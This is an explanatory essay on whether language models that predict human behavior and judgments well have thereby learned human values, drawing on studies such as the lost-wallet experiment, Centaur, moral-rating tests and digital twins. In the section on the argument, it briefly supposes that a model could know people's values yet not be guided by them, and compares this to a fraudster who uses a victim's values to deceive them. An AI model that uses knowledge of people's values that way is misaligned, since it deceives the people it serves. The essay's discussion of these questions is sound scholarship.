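# Does accurate prediction of human behavior imply that a model has learned human values?

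## The inference from prediction to values

Language models are neural networks trained on an enormous body of mostly human-written text to assign probabilities to what comes next. Some now predict people's choices and judgments well, but it is disputed whether this shows that they have learned what people value, or only how people act and what they say. The answer matters for value learning, which aims to give an AI system its goals by having it learn what people value instead of writing the goals down.

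Suppose a stranger hands in a wallet at a hotel reception desk, says it was lying in the street, and leaves. The wallet holds business cards with the owner's name and email address, a grocery list, a key, and a little over thirteen dollars. Suppose a language model correctly predicts that the receptionist will probably write to the owner, and would be more likely to do so if the wallet held more cash. What must the model know to make these predictions?

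The scene comes from a field experiment reported in *Civic honesty around the globe* (2019). Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues handed in 17,303 wallets at banks, theaters, post offices, hotels and public offices in 40 countries. Employees reported 40 percent of the wallets without money and 51 percent of those holding the equivalent of $13.45. In the United States, the United Kingdom and Poland, where some wallets held $94.15, the rate was 46 percent with no money, 61 percent with $13.45 and 72 percent with $94.15. The researchers also asked 299 people to forecast the American results, and most expected the rate to fall as the amount of money rose. The average forecast was 73 percent for the wallet without money and 55 percent for the fullest one.

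Cohn and colleagues explain the pattern with four motives. The cash and the effort of getting in touch discourage reporting, while concern for the owner and a dislike of seeing oneself as a thief encourage it. To isolate concern for the owner, they left the key out of some wallets, since a key is valuable to the owner but not to the receptionist. Recipients reported wallets with a key 9.2 percentage points more often. In surveys, people said that keeping a wallet would feel more like stealing the more money it held, but the key did not reliably change this. On their account, extra cash increases the temptation to keep the wallet, but it increases the dislike of seeing oneself as a thief by more.

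A model could use these motives to make the correct forecast, but it could also have learned only that fuller wallets are returned more often, or have seen the published result in its training text. It also needs some facts that have little to do with what people care about. *Randomized studies in China show that studying and promoting civic honesty needs to consider local norms* (Hung, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) found that Chinese participants were more likely to label their belongings with a contact on WeChat, a messaging app, than with an email address. A forecaster who did not know this could mistake unfamiliarity with email for dishonesty.

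### How a language model learns to predict

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the network gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the training program looks up how much probability went to the token that actually came next. The penalty, called the prediction loss, is the average negative logarithm of that probability:

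L = −(1/T) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, and the sum runs over all T positions. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of 0.5, the loss at that position is 0.69, and if it gave a probability of 0.05, the loss is 3.0. The program then adjusts the network's billions of parameters to lower the loss, and repeats this across the whole body of text.

The formula has no term for people or values. A novel, a court report and a forum thread about a found wallet are all strings of tokens, and a model learns something about the finder's motives only insofar as this helps it predict the next token. To forecast behavior, a researcher describes a situation in words and compares the probabilities the model assigns to different continuations, or asks the model what the person will do.

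The chatbots that most people use have had further training after pretraining. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, developers fit a scoring rule to the ratings, and an automated process adjusts the model to produce answers that score well. The ratings add information about what people approve of, but the inference from prediction to values is mainly about what the model learned in pretraining, before people rated its answers.

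### What counts as a value

A person's values are what they care about, as distinct from what they do, say or believe. The receptionist may care about honesty, strangers and her own income. Writing the email, or not writing it, is behavior. If she believes that keeping the wallet would be theft, she is making a moral judgment, and she can still keep the wallet.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". The receptionist can prefer going home on time to writing an email tonight and still value honesty. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a list of preferences leaves out much of that reasoning and many of those values.

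Reward is a more technical notion. A reward function is a rule giving each situation and action a number for how much the agent wants it. Researchers in machine learning often infer such numbers from choices, and the most common assumption they use, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, is Boltzmann rationality:

P(c) ∝ exp(β · E[U(c)])

The probability of a choice c grows with its expected utility E[U(c)], and β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 choices are random, and as β grows, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1. If we treat the wallet-reporting rates from the three countries as the choice probabilities of one typical recipient and set β to 1, the utility of reporting the wallet minus the utility of not reporting it is −0.16 with no money inside, 0.45 with $13.45 and 0.94 with $94.15. These differences reproduce the three rates exactly,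 but someone who had only the numbers could not distinguish concern for the owner from the dislike of feeling like a thief, or tell that either motive existed.

Disciplines also define values differently. Psychologists mostly treat values as facts about a person's mind. Schwartz (2022) describes them as beliefs tied to feelings. These beliefs refer to desirable goals, apply across situations and are ranked by importance. Trade-offs among values guide action, and people are rarely aware of their values until two that they cherish conflict. Schwartz's theory identifies ten basic personal values, including benevolence, security, achievement and power.

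Economists treat preferences as rankings of options. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry, economists have largely not followed him, though philosophers still argue about what economists mean by preferences. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, calls the choice-based theory "completely untenable" and takes preferences to be a person's overall evaluations of the options.

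Some philosophers tie value to what a person would endorse on reflection. David Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), proposed that values are all and only the things people would tend to value under ideal conditions for valuing. Michael Smith, in *Exploring the Implications of the Dispositional Theory of Value*, gives a related account on which judging something desirable means believing that one would want it if one were in a suitably idealized state.

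These differences change what a model would have to learn. Schwartz's values are facts about people as they are now, and text contains much evidence about them. It is harder to infer what people would care about under ideal conditions, because those conditions may never have held for anyone whose words or actions were recorded.

### Predicting, representing and being guided

The weakest reading of "the model has learned human values" is that the model predicts behavior that depends on values. John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) illustrates the weakness of this reading with an imagined computer model that simulates every molecule of a group of people. The model predicts whatever they do, and in one sense it contains all the information about their values, which are embedded in the simulation just as they are in the people. Yet nobody could use it to tell a machine what those people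 care about without first working out which features of the molecules amount to caring.

"Learned human values" can also mean that the model has an internal representation of what people value. An internal representation is a state inside a model that carries information about something, that the model uses as information about that thing, and that can be wrong. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that if carrying information were enough, a person's heart rate would represent the person's excitement. The use condition matters because information can be easy to read from a network without affecting what the network does.

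The condition that a representation can be wrong is more contested. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. That person's visual system carries as much information as anyone else's, so information alone gives no ground for calling its state a misrepresentation. Harding, a philosopher, proposed in 2023 that a representation in a language model must carry information, be used by the model, and be capable of misrepresenting. *Representation in large language models* (2025) accepts conditions close to the first two but argues that the third is unnecessary.

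In the wallet example, such a representation might be a pattern of activity that tracks how much the receptionist cares about the owner. It would have to influence the forecast, and it could make the forecast wrong, for instance by representing a brusque but kind receptionist as indifferent.

On the strongest reading, the model is guided by human values, meaning that it uses them to choose its own actions as well as to predict other people's. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) holds that language models can imitate human value judgments very closely while having only "acquired preferences", whereas organisms that must keep themselves alive have inherent values. To be guided by human values, a model's own choices must depend on what people care about, but the model does not need inherent values. Predicting other people's choices does not establish that the model's own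 choices depend on what people care about.

### The argument in steps

People often move from prediction to values in a single sentence. Heylighen writes that because language models learn statistical patterns from human text, they "implicitly absorb human values as well as knowledge". Spelled out, the reasoning runs:

1. The model predicts human behavior accurately.
2. Values are among the main causes of that behavior.
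3. Accurate prediction requires representing the main causes of what one predicts.
4. So the model represents human values.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim, and the results vary with the task. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) reports that the agents match human experiments in their initial behavior but not in how that behavior develops.

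Premise 2 restricts what "values" can mean. It fits the psychologists' definition, on which values motivate people to act. It does not fit a definition of preferences as a summary of someone's choices, because a summary of choices cannot be among the causes of those choices. A good predictor would automatically capture preferences defined this way, but only in the sense that the molecular simulation does. Premise 2 also does not clearly fit a definition of values as what a person would value under ideal conditions, because those values may not influence what she actually does.

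Premise 3 links success at prediction to what is inside the model. Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave a well-known statement of it in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means "you understand the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He added that people's behavior comes from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, and that a system could deduce all of these from next-token prediction. The researcher Beren Millidge reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons in *Should We Be Behaviourist About AIs Values* (2025). Millidge expects neural networks to learn values close to human ones, partly because people write so much about right and wrong, and partly because human values came out of a similar learning process.

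Many hopes for AI need a further step that their holders often leave unstated:

5. A system that represents human values is guided by them, or developers can readily make it so.

This conclusion does not follow from 1 to 4. A fraudster may know a victim's values in detail and use that knowledge only to decide how to deceive them.

### What value learning stands to gain

Value learning is appealing because human values are hard to specify by hand. Heylighen describes a shopper who cares about price, safety, sustainability, beauty and many other things. Even if the list were cut to 24 criteria, nobody could say exactly how a product scores on each or how much each should count. People are also unaware of many of the values they rely on, so they cannot write them down for a programmer. King Midas, for example, wished for everything he touched to turn to gold without specifying that he also wanted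 to be able to eat.

If pretraining already produces a representation of what people value, developers could skip most of that work. They would need to find the representation and get a system to act on it. Wentworth therefore considers the hard part to be pointing to values within a model, rather than getting a model that contains them.

If a model only predicts behavior, the same plan would give a system the goal of matching a forecast of what people do. The forecast for the wallet with $94.15 includes the 28 percent of recipients who never wrote to the owner. Some of them may not have cared, and others may have meant to write and forgotten. A system guided by the forecast would treat both groups alike.

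Even if a model represents people very well, its developers must still choose what to align it with. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes between aligning AI with instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values, and argues that the differences are significant. In a summary of the paper, Gabriel also separates the technical question of how to encode values in a machine from the normative question of which values to encode. Predictive accuracy is relevant to the technical question, but it does not determine whose values should count when people disagree.

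Even Wentworth, who is sympathetic to the argument, thought a model could easily represent human values without being guided by them. In 2020, before chatbots came into wide use, he estimated about a 70 percent chance that systems trained for predictive power would end up with a simple embedding of human values. If they did, he gave only a 10 to 20 percent chance that further training would produce a system aligned with those values.

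## How accurately models predict people

The argument from prediction to values assumes that models predict human behavior accurately. Whether they do depends heavily on the test. A model given records of how a thousand receptionists dealt with a lost wallet can predict what the next receptionist will do by repeating the most common outcome. Predicting what that receptionist would do in a situation nobody has recorded requires much more knowledge.

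### A ladder of tests

Five kinds of test, ordered roughly from easiest to hardest, separate these cases:

1. New people on a known task. The model has records of some receptionists with a lost wallet and predicts what others did.
2. A reworded task. The description of the wallet changes, sometimes by only a word or two that alters the meaning.
3. A new task. The model has records about wallets and predicts what people do when a shop gives them too much change.
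4. Behavior generated over many steps. The model plays a receptionist through a month of shifts, and each choice it produces becomes part of the history from which it produces the next.
5. Behavior after an intervention on its causes. An experimenter puts more cash in the wallet or takes out the key, and the model predicts how the reporting rate changes.

Rewording a test shows whether a model relies on familiar phrases, and a new task shows whether it has learned only the regularities of the old one. A model that generates behavior freely can't rely on a real person's earlier choices. An intervention can break correlations that held only because nobody had changed their causes. Each test can measure how well a model predicts a group's average or one particular person, who is usually harder to predict.

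Shah, Warstadt and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* that a model can fit a dataset well overall and still fail to predict the difference between conditions that the experiment was designed to test.

### Centaur

Centaur is the broadest attempt to predict people with one model. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) describe it as able to "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". They wrote out 160 psychology experiments as text to make Psych-101, a dataset of 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 participants. Each record covers one participant's whole session, including the instructions, every choice and its outcome.

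They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open language model from Meta, by training it further on this narrower material. They left the original parameters unchanged and trained only small components added to the network's layers, together equal to 0.15 percent of its size. They computed the prediction loss only on the tokens that recorded a participant's response, so Centaur learned to predict choices and not the wording of the instructions. One pass through the data took about five days on a single processor.

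For the test with new people, the researchers trained on data from 90 percent of each experiment's participants and predicted the behavior of the remaining 10 percent. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and 14 specialist models, mostly from cognitive science. These include prospect theory, which describes how people choose between gambles, and learning models in which an option becomes more attractive after it yields a reward. The table shows the average prediction loss (lower is better) for this test and three harder ones.

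| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialist model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, known experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Known task with a new cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Known kind of task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 corresponds to a probability of about 0.64 for the choice the person actually made, and a loss of 0.56 to about 0.57. Centaur beat the specialist models in all but one experiment, but the comparison somewhat favors it, as Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*. Binz and colleagues gave each specialist model one set of parameters for all participants, whereas psychologists usually fit such models to each person and test them on that person's remaining choices.

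The new cover story was for the two-step task, which psychologists use to distinguish people who plan ahead from people who repeat whatever last earned a reward. In Psych-101 the participants travel by spaceship in search of treasure, and in the new version they ride magic carpets. The test with a third option used a bandit task, in which people choose repeatedly among options with unknown rewards. Psych-101 contained bandit tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The specialist model's high loss on this test shows that parameters fitted to a two-option task transferred badly. A model fitted to the new task might do much better.

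The logical reasoning test was further from Centaur's training data, because the researchers had excluded all studies of logical reasoning. Centaur predicted responses better than Llama, but its loss of 1.65 corresponds to a probability of only about 0.19 for a participant's response. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur also predicted behavior well in six other experiments outside the training data, including moral decisions and economic games. A smaller version of Centaur predicted well close to its training data but generalized less robustly.

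Centaur was also used to simulate players. In a bandit task called the horizon task, the simulated players earned an average of 54.12 points, compared with 52.78 for people. In the two-step task, some simulated players planned ahead, some repeated choices that had been rewarded, and others mixed the two strategies. People vary in the same way.

In another experiment, Centaur had to guess what another player would do in an economic game. The other player was either a person or an artificial agent whose choices had matching statistics. Centaur guessed correctly 64 percent of the time for human players and 35 percent for artificial ones, and people in the original study showed the same pattern. This suggests that Centaur does not continue all regular sequences equally well.

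Most of Psych-101 concerns learning and decision-making, and in many tasks the experimenter tells participants what to aim for, such as points or treasure. A model can then predict choices without information about what participants care about outside the laboratory. In an example from Binz and colleagues, participants chose between two products after seeing four experts' ratings of each. A weighted average of just two rules of thumb, one counting the positive ratings and the other favoring the most reliable expert, fitted their choices about as well as Centaur did.

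### Removing the instructions and letting Centaur play

If Centaur predicts people by inferring what they are trying to do, its predictions should get much worse without a description of the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (2025), Xie and Zhu removed crucial information from the instructions and found that Centaur still did much better than the specialist models. But it might have been able to infer the missing information from the remaining text.

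Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur predicts people best and changed the text in three ways. In the first version, they deleted the instructions but kept the account of what each participant saw and chose. In the second, they deleted everything except the sequence of choices. In the third, they replaced the instructions with an order to output the letter J every time.

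Centaur still beat the specialist models on all four tasks both without instructions and with the misleading instruction. Given only the sequence of choices, it beat them on two. It did significantly better with the original text in every case, so it does use the context. But Liu and Ding conclude that it does not truly understand the instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues, such as whether a person tends to repeat or alternate choices.

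The misleading order is weaker evidence for this conclusion than the version with only the choices. The records showed that participants had not been pressing J every time, and a sensible forecaster who saw someone ignore an order would expect that person to go on ignoring it. The version with only the choices contained no options, payoffs or goals, yet Centaur still predicted people better than the specialist models on half the tasks. On those tasks, at least, its advantage did not depend on information about what anyone wanted.

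Namazova and colleagues tested free generation and used a simple example to explain why it is harder than prediction. Suppose one of two options pays off 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and after 50 rounds the two swap. People notice the change and switch within several rounds. A rule that says "repeat the last choice" predicts their choices correctly on almost every round, because people seldom switch. But when the rule has to generate the choices itself, it keeps repeating the same one, even after the swap.

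Centaur was run on this task 32 times. It predicted choices better than Llama did, but when it played by itself, it switched only weakly after the rewards were swapped, and in some runs it kept choosing the option that was no longer rewarded. Llama played more like an adaptive learner. The choices the models had to predict came from a simple learning model, not from people, which limits what this task shows about human behavior.

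The horizon task, named for the number of choices a player has left, used data from 31 people. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they can still use what they learn. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a specialist model, but when it generated its own choices, it did not explore more when it had more of them left. Unlike people, it also did not choose the better option more often as the rounds went on.

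Binz and colleagues had reported human-like scores and a human-like level of exploration on the same task. A simulated player can earn an ordinary score without playing as people do, so the scores do not conflict with Namazova and colleagues' results. The two teams' findings on exploration are harder to reconcile, and Namazova and colleagues measured the effect the task was designed to reveal. They thank Marcel Binz for advice on using and evaluating Centaur, so they are less likely to have run it badly.

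Centaur also did poorly on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data. Players must discover an unstated rule, such as sorting by color, and notice when it changes. A specialist model predicted and imitated people better than Centaur did, and Centaur made far more of both kinds of error that people make. This failure on a new task contrasts with the successes that Binz and colleagues report.

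Behavior over many steps was also where the simulated societies mentioned earlier diverged from people.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) also question what Centaur's training added. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, they used software to look up a description of the two-step task and insert it into other language models' prompts. Without special training on the task, these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur, and in some cases the difference was not statistically significant. Binz and colleagues had found that Centaur's internal states predict brain activity during the task better than Llama's, but Da Pelo and colleagues report that models without Centaur's training can match brain activity closely too.

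These results do not make the predictions less accurate. If anything, they support the premise that language models predict people well, since ordinary models needed only a description of the task. Da Pelo and colleagues object to treating human-level performance as evidence of human-like mechanisms, which they call the ascription fallacy. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) makes a related objection, calling Centaur a step toward a model of behavior without cognition. It adds that Centaur would probably model any data with some statistical regularity, whether or not people produced them.

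### Attitudes and moral judgments

Attitudes and moral judgments are closer to values than choices between slot machines. Predicting them can also test whether a model has learned more than which sentences resemble each other. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?* (2025), Ma and Powell asked 376 Americans how much they agreed with 64 statements on a wide range of topics. Some of the strongest correlations were between statements with no words or subject in common. For example, people who wanted the government to prioritize climate change also tended to think that more guns are bad for society (a correlation of 0.58).

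The researchers gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model from OpenAI, an answer to one statement and asked it to predict the same person's answer to another. They repeated this for every pair of statements and every possible answer, using 20,160 prompts, and calculated the correlations that the predictions implied. These correlated strongly with the human correlations (r = 0.80), and almost as strongly for pairs of statements with dissimilar meanings (r = 0.77). GPT-4o therefore predicted fairly well which attitudes go together, but it exaggerated how strongly they are linked. The human correlations lay between −0.65 and 0.76, while many of the model's were close to −1 or 1, as if everyone sided with one of two camps on every issue.

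Predictions for individuals were much weaker. Given three or eight of a person's answers, GPT-4o chose the right one of five options 40 to 45 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent by chance. But a statistical model trained on the human answers was right only 44 to 50 percent of the time with the same information. GPT-4o's improvement over chance was roughly three quarters of that model's, and much of the remaining error comes from how little a few answers reveal about a person.

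Early results for moral judgments looked even better. In 2023, Dillion and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios and people's ratings. A correlation that high is easier to reach when the scenarios range from kindness to cruelty, because a model can score well just by rating the good deeds above the bad ones. The scenarios had also appeared in published studies, so the model may have seen them in training.

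Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, rewrote 30 of these scenarios to change their meaning while changing as few words as possible. They had 374 people each rate either the original or the rewritten versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The table compares the average human ratings with those of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

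| Original → rewritten | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Looked for a found briefcase's owner → its key | 3.36 → −0.47 | 3.64 → 3.74 |
| Campaigned to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Set traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
| Rescued a kitten from a tree → a tree from a kitten | 3.05 → 0.80 | 3.78 → 3.61 |

Rewriting the scenarios changed human ratings by an average of 2.20 points, but it changed GPT-4o-mini's ratings by only 0.42. Centaur's ratings changed by 1.25 points, which was closer to the human result but barely more than the 1.18 points for the Llama model it was built on. For all four models in the study, including GPT-3.5, the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.97–0.99 on the original scenarios to about 0.5–0.6 on the rewritten ones. Schröder and colleagues argue that language models generalize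 to text with similar wording rather than similar meaning.

Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) reply in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* that many of the rewritten scenarios make little sense, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten, on which people have no settled view. They wrote 72 new scenarios that varied how much help or harm was done, how vulnerable the victim was and whether the act was intentional, and collected ratings from 727 people. Four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.89 to 0.95 on the new scenarios, compared with 0.97 to 0.98 on the old ones. GPT-5, from August 2025, was the most recent of the four and reached 0.97 across both sets.

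The two studies probably disagree because they rewrote scenarios differently. The models did well on new scenarios that read like ordinary ones, but failed on near copies of familiar sentences in which one word changed the moral verdict. Newer models do not explain the disagreement, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini were tested in both studies and did well on the new scenarios in the second. Strange wording cannot be the whole explanation for the failures either, because the sentence about prisoners is perfectly clear and GPT-4o-mini still rated freeing the rightfully convicted as highly ethical. However, Ma and Powell's results show that a model of the same generation can go beyond surface similarity when it predicts attitudes.

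Dillion and colleagues also tested two models on a survey of family values in 32 countries. The survey data came out after both models had finished training, so neither could have memorized the results. GPT-4.1's predictions of each country's average answers correlated with the real averages at 0.60, and Llama 3.3's at 0.50. Both figures are well below those for American moral scenarios, though the questions also differ. GPT-4.1's predictions were among its most accurate for the United States and were least accurate for Japan, Greece, France, Taiwan and Denmark.

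Accuracy also depends on how researchers ask. One common method is to ask a model the same question hundreds of times and treat the answers as a sample of the population. Dillion and colleagues found this to be among the worst ways to recover how much people disagree. The models generally did better when asked directly what share of people would give each answer, or how widely the answers would spread. So a model can have information about disagreement that does not appear when it answers as a single respondent.

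### Particular people

To predict a particular person, developers can build a digital twin, a language model given a large amount of information about that person and set up to answer as them. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions on their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. They then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies and compared 1,784 of them with their twins on 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or apply for a job.

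The researchers scored accuracy by how close the twin's answer was to the person's, relative to the range of the scale. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. For each question, they also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their twins' answers, which shows whether the twins' answers reflect differences between people.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation |
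|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| No information about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |

Almost 90 percent of the improvement from random answers to an accuracy of 0.748 came without any information about the person. The hundreds of answers on personality and preferences did not significantly improve on the accuracy that 14 demographic facts gave. They did raise the correlation, but only to 0.197, which accounts for about 4 percent of the differences between people.

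The twins estimated group averages better, though not very well. Their average answer differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation, which Peng and colleagues equate to the error from surveying about ten people. Their answers also varied less than real people's. According to Scimex's summary of the study, *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*, the twins tended to answer as a typical member of a demographic group, matched people with high incomes and education more closely, were too optimistic about technology and human behavior, and were more rational than the people they modeled.

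Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* describes an earlier project with a more favorable result. Stanford researchers used two-hour interviews to build agents that simulate 1,052 people, then tested the agents on a general social survey, a personality questionnaire, economic games and experiments. On the social survey, the agents matched participants' answers 85 percent as accurately as the participants matched their own answers when they took it again.

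The results differ partly because the Stanford team calculated correlations across questions for each person, while Peng and colleagues calculated them across people for each question. If nearly everyone approves of honesty and disapproves of theft, an agent that knows only this will get a high correlation across questions for each person, even though it cannot tell any two people apart. Peng and colleagues also note that the Stanford data are not public, which makes it hard to tell how much the interviews overlapped with the test questions.

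Dillion and colleagues got a similar result when they gave Llama the age, sex, country, education, employment, religion and place of residence of 16,000 survey participants. Llama's predictions correlated with the participants' answers at 0.28, and even that partly reflects knowledge of which survey items most people agree with, because the figure combines all the items.

Models therefore predict what people in general think much more accurately than what a given person thinks. This matters for the argument about values because people differ in what they care about. A system could accurately predict the average American's view of family life but do little better than guessing at how one woman ranks her career against living near her parents.

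### The effects of interventions

Predicting the result of an experiment on people requires predicting the effect of an intervention. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) summarizes early evidence that GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects across a wide range of social science experiments, in many cases more reliably than human experts. Some of the studies were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have read their results. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues published this test in *Nature* in 2026. Models also predicted the results of field experiments in economics, but less accurately where gender, ethnicity or social norms mattered.

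Human forecasts can be easy to beat, since most people got even the direction of the wallet result wrong. The size of an effect is harder to predict than its direction. Peng and colleagues cite earlier work in which language models overestimated the effects of experiments. They also note that in the first study of the twins they used, the twins reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found in people.

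A model can also come close to the data in every condition and still get the effect wrong. Recipients in the three countries reported 46 percent of the wallets without money and 72 percent of those with the most money. A model that predicted 59 percent for both would be off by only 13 points each time, but would imply that money makes no difference. *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) makes the general point.

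Most of these experiments change people's circumstances or what they read. The wallet study changed the cash and the key, but not how much recipients cared about strangers. A model that predicted the effects of both changes might still fail if recipients came to care more or less about the owner while the wallet stayed the same. Testing the model on that change would show much more directly whether its predictions track what people value.

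### How far up the ladder the evidence reaches

The evidence that models predict people accurately is strongest for new people on known tasks, where even Centaur's critics accept that it predicts well. The evidence is also good for average moral judgments in newly written scenarios, at least among Americans, but models from 2024 made errors when small changes reversed the meaning of a familiar sentence. Results on new tasks are mixed, and the clearest successes involve tasks that resemble the old ones. The evidence is weakest for behavior generated over many steps. Models predict the direction of an intervention's effect well, but its size less well. Whatever the task, predictions about a particular person are much less accurate than predictions about the average.

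Models therefore predict typical responses in fairly familiar situations accurately, but they do not yet do so for people in general. Most of the models in these studies date from 2023 to 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Even perfect predictions would not show that a model had the right account of why people act as they do.

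## Fitting the evidence and being true

Philosophers of science have long disagreed about what a theory's predictive success shows about things nobody can observe. Bas van Fraassen gave an influential answer in *The Scientific Image* (1980), where he calls a theory empirically adequate exactly when "what it says about the observable things and events in the world is true" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism*). Any claims the theory makes about atoms, fields or other unobservable causes can be false without making it less adequate.

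Scientific realists hold that science aims at a literally true account of the world, and that anyone who accepts a theory believes it to be true. Van Fraassen's view, constructive empiricism, separates accepting a theory from believing it to be true. A physicist who accepts atomic theory in his sense uses it to design experiments, but has to believe only that it is empirically adequate. Van Fraassen argues that scientists need to believe no more than this to take full advantage of a theory, and that also believing in atoms adds a risk of error. Realists answer that so much successful prediction would be a miracle if the theory were not at least roughly true.

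A theory makes claims about causes, whereas a language model only outputs probabilities. To apply the distinction to a language model, we have to treat whatever it uses to make its predictions as an account of people. A researcher who relies on Centaur to plan a psychology experiment accepts that account in van Fraassen's sense. Someone who concludes that Centaur has learned what the participants value also believes that the account is true.

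High test scores do not even establish empirical adequacy, which requires a theory to be right about every observable event, including those nobody recorded and those still to come. GPT-4o-mini's moral ratings matched people's almost perfectly until Schröder and colleagues changed a few words in each scenario. Inferring values from a good score therefore takes two steps, one from the score to adequacy and another from adequacy to the causes of behavior. Some critics say that van Fraassen has no grounds for accepting the first step and refusing the second, since theories that fit everything observed so far can still make different predictions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* defends him on the grounds that he admits belief in adequacy is risky but considers belief in truth much riskier.

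### What is observable in a person

Van Fraassen counts something as observable if people could perceive it with their unaided senses in the right circumstances. Jupiter's moons qualify, because an astronaut could see them up close, but a particle that leaves a trail in a cloud chamber does not. By this standard, other people can observe what the receptionist does with the wallet and what she says about it, but not what she cares about. She may feel guilt herself, but her report of it is value talk, and Schwartz's theory implies that she is often unaware of her values.

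De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, treats values as psychological facts and represents each one as an outcome paired with a number for how the person would judge that outcome if they encountered it. People can therefore value things they have never thought about. For example, De Font-Reaulx values not having a scorpion in the bedroom, but has never had the chance to show this by running away from one.

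On this definition, many of a person's values never affect anything they do, because most possible outcomes never happen. A model could be right about everything a woman ever does or says and still be wrong about how she would judge a technology that nobody invents.

### Rival accounts of the same evidence

Underdetermination occurs when the evidence fits several incompatible accounts and does not settle which is right. Kyle Stanford's entry on the subject in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy begins with a shopper who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but the shopper may have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples.

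Stanford calls underdetermination contrastive when a body of evidence supports more than one theory well. Defenders of the idea often compare it to drawing a curve through points on a graph. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Adding a point rules out infinitely many of them but still leaves infinitely many.

Some cases are transient, meaning that further evidence could settle them. In the wallet experiment, people were more likely to report wallets that held more money. This fits the explanation that keeping more money makes people feel more like thieves, but it also fits the explanation that they feel sorrier for an owner who has lost more. Cohn and colleagues gathered further evidence about these motives by leaving the key out of some wallets.

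In other cases, no possible observation could decide between two versions of a theory. Van Fraassen gives the example of Newton, who believed that the universe as a whole is at rest. Newton's laws give exactly the same predictions if the whole universe is moving at a constant speed in one direction.

In *Underdetermination and Theoretical Virtues*, Tulodziecki doubts that the distinction between transient and permanent underdetermination is very helpful. When a theory fails a test, its defender can usually change another assumption so that the theory again fits the evidence as well as its rival, and can do so again after the next test. A series of transient cases can therefore last indefinitely.

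### Blaming the want or the belief

The French physicist Pierre Duhem explained in the early twentieth century why such repairs are possible. A hypothesis yields predictions only together with other assumptions, such as assumptions about how the instruments work. When a prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but logic does not determine which. Stanford calls this holist underdetermination.

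Astronomers faced this choice when Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. They kept the theory, gave up the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury also strayed, they tried the same approach and predicted a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan did not exist, and Einstein's general relativity eventually explained Mercury's orbit.

Duhem restricted his argument to physics. In the mid-twentieth century, W. V. O. Quine extended it to everything people believe. If someone expects to see brick houses on Elm Street and finds none, they can give up that belief or decide that they are on a different street. As a last resort, they could even conclude that they are hallucinating.

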